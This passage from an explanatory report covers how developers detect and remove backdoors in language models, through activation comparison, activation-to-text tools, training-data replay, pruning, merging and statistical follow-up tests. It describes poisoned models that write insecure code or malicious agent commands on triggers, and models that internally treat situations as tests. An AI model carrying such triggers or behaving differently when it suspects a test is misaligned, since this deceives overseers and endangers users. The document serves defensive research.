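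If the exact base model isn't available, another clean model can sometimes replace it. Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tune a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The fine-tuned model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, because none of those prompts activates it, so the two models should differ most near the trigger. In one test, the backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger scored about 204 standard deviations above harmless ones, and similar prompts without it scored 3.7. For a backdoor that required both a claim to work for the federal government and a question about policy, the scores were much closer, at 7.0 and 3.7.

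The method can point an auditor to the right subject only if the test prompts include something close to the trigger. The researchers deliberately added a few groups of such prompts to their pool, so a pool written without knowing the trigger might do worse.

Cryptographers have proved that an attacker who directly sets the weights of certain simple networks can hide a backdoor from any efficient test. Khilar points out that these proofs don't cover attackers who can only poison the training data, so there is more hope of detecting their backdoors.

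### Translating internal activity into text

Finding a backdoor would be easier if auditors could read a model's activations directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The reward increased with the accuracy of the reconstruction.

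Anthropic used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases where the model internally treated a situation as a test without saying so in its output. This matters for validation because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in normal use. On a separate benchmark, AI agents with the tool were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without seeing its training data. The tool's training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, though, so auditors have to confirm them in other ways.

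Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team is concerned that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking internally, so it sees a more urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. When used to find backdoors, translating activations into text has the same weakness as probes, because a description of the model's activity on harmless prompts may contain no sign of the trigger.

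Knowing the harmful behaviour doesn't necessarily reveal the trigger either. Qin, Hua and colleagues gave their tools a description of what a backdoor did and tried to recover a trigger based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. This training changes the model, so a developer should try it on a copy.

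### Running the training data back through the model

A backdoor learned from explicit examples has its trigger somewhere in the training data, so a developer who has that data doesn't need to guess every trigger. Banerjee's proposal to run all the training data through the finished model relies on this.

The archive has to be unaltered, because the replay finds nothing if an attacker deleted the poisoned documents after training. The developer also has to recognise bad output, which Banerjee thinks may be manageable because only a few hidden behaviours would be truly dangerous.

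Processing a token takes about a third of the work of training on it, so even one pass over a pre-training corpus takes roughly a third as much computation as the original training run. The model also has to generate text for its behaviour to be observed. If a developer cut Instella-MoE's 7.1 trillion tokens into prompts of 1,000 tokens and generated 100 tokens after each, the model would write 7.1 billion answers, totalling 710 billion tokens. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 100,000 would leave about 71,000 for people to check.

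The position of each cut matters too. If a prompt contains the trigger followed by the attacker's gibberish, even a clean model may continue with gibberish. The prompt has to stop just after the trigger, but the developer doesn't know where that is. Trying many positions multiplies the compute needed.

Even a perfect replay would miss some backdoors. Inductive backdoors have triggers that never appear in the data, and editing the weights or swapping the model leaves no trace in the data either. The replay could also miss the most successful attack that Hu and colleagues tested, in which ordinary prose stated the rule an agent should follow. The trigger is in the text, but the model may produce the malicious command only when working as an agent. To find this backdoor, the developer would have to extract likely triggers from the prose and put them into realistic agent tasks.

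Replay is much more practical for fine-tuning data than for pre-training data. A file of 50,000 traces is small enough to replay several times, with the model acting in the setting where the company will use it. Developers could do this for every purchased dataset and reserve a full pre-training replay for cases with strong evidence of tampering.

### Can a developer remove a backdoor?

More training on clean data is the simplest remedy, but it left the backdoors in Boisvert and colleagues' checkpoints largely intact.

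If developers know the trigger, they can train the model to respond normally to it, but they also need to test variants of the trigger, because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also activate backdoors. If they don't know the trigger, they can try latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity and trains it to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a targeted version of this training improved backdoor removal in the models tested.

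Pruning deletes or resets the parts of a model that seem responsible for a backdoor. Those parts are hard to find because the ones that respond to a trigger may not control the behaviour. When Khilar restored the original value of every weight that the detection method had read, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) had more success with models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Removing certain patterns from the activations passed between layers suppressed the switch. Other patterns identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language.

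Merging averages the suspect's weights with those of a clean model:

W = (1 − α)W_suspect + αW_clean

With α = 0.5, merging halves every difference between the two models, useful or harmful. The backdoor may stop working, but the model may also lose some of what it learned in fine-tuning. The clean model must have the same architecture and usually the same base, and merging can't help if that base was already poisoned. Instella-MoE's developers averaged three variants that came from one checkpoint, so a backdoor in that checkpoint could have survived in all three and in their average.

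Reese and colleagues call removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance an unsolved problem. Some methods in TrojAI did well at reducing a backdoor's success while preserving accuracy, but none could guarantee a clean model. A removal method could also hide a backdoor instead of removing it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied methods that try to make a model forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most appeared to conceal the knowledge instead of removing it.

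A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't test whether any of these repairs worked. Retraining from a checkpoint saved before the poisoned data entered training is more reliable but can cost much more.

### What to do with an uncertain result

Suppose a scanner suggests a phrase, and the model writes insecure code in 3 of 100 tests with the phrase and in none of 100 without it. If the phrase had no effect, all three failures would occur in the tests with the phrase about 12% of the time. The developer should hold the release and run more tests, say 1,000 of each kind. If the model then failed 30 tests with the phrase and none without it, that would be very strong evidence that the phrase has an effect.

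The developer should next test the phrase on a clean model. If it has the same effect there, the cause may be a natural weakness that needs fixing but doesn't point to an attacker. The developer should also try parts of the phrase, related topics and realistic agent tasks, since the real trigger may be broader than the scanner's candidate.

Testing earlier checkpoints can show when the behaviour began. The developer can then investigate first the data, code and accounts that were active between the last unaffected checkpoint and the first affected one. Some backdoors don't show until later training teaches the model the right format, so the developer should give a copy of each checkpoint the same short round of clean fine-tuning before testing it. Otherwise, the developer could mistakenly attribute poisoning from pre-training to the fine-tuning stage.

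Training comparison models on different data can narrow the search further. If the developer suspects a purchased dataset, they can repeat the fine-tuning without it and check whether the phrase still triggers the behaviour. A third model, trained on the same prompts with trusted answers, would show whether the supplier's answers caused the behaviour. It is best to keep the rest of the mixture the same, because clean data from other suppliers can help activate a backdoor.

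If the result is still unclear, the decision should depend on what the model will be able to do. A model that summarises public documents for a person to read can do less harm than an agent with access to passwords and a command line. Rebuilding the agent's model from trusted data is probably worth the cost. If the company can't do that, it should keep the agent away from sensitive systems and require a person to approve its important actions.
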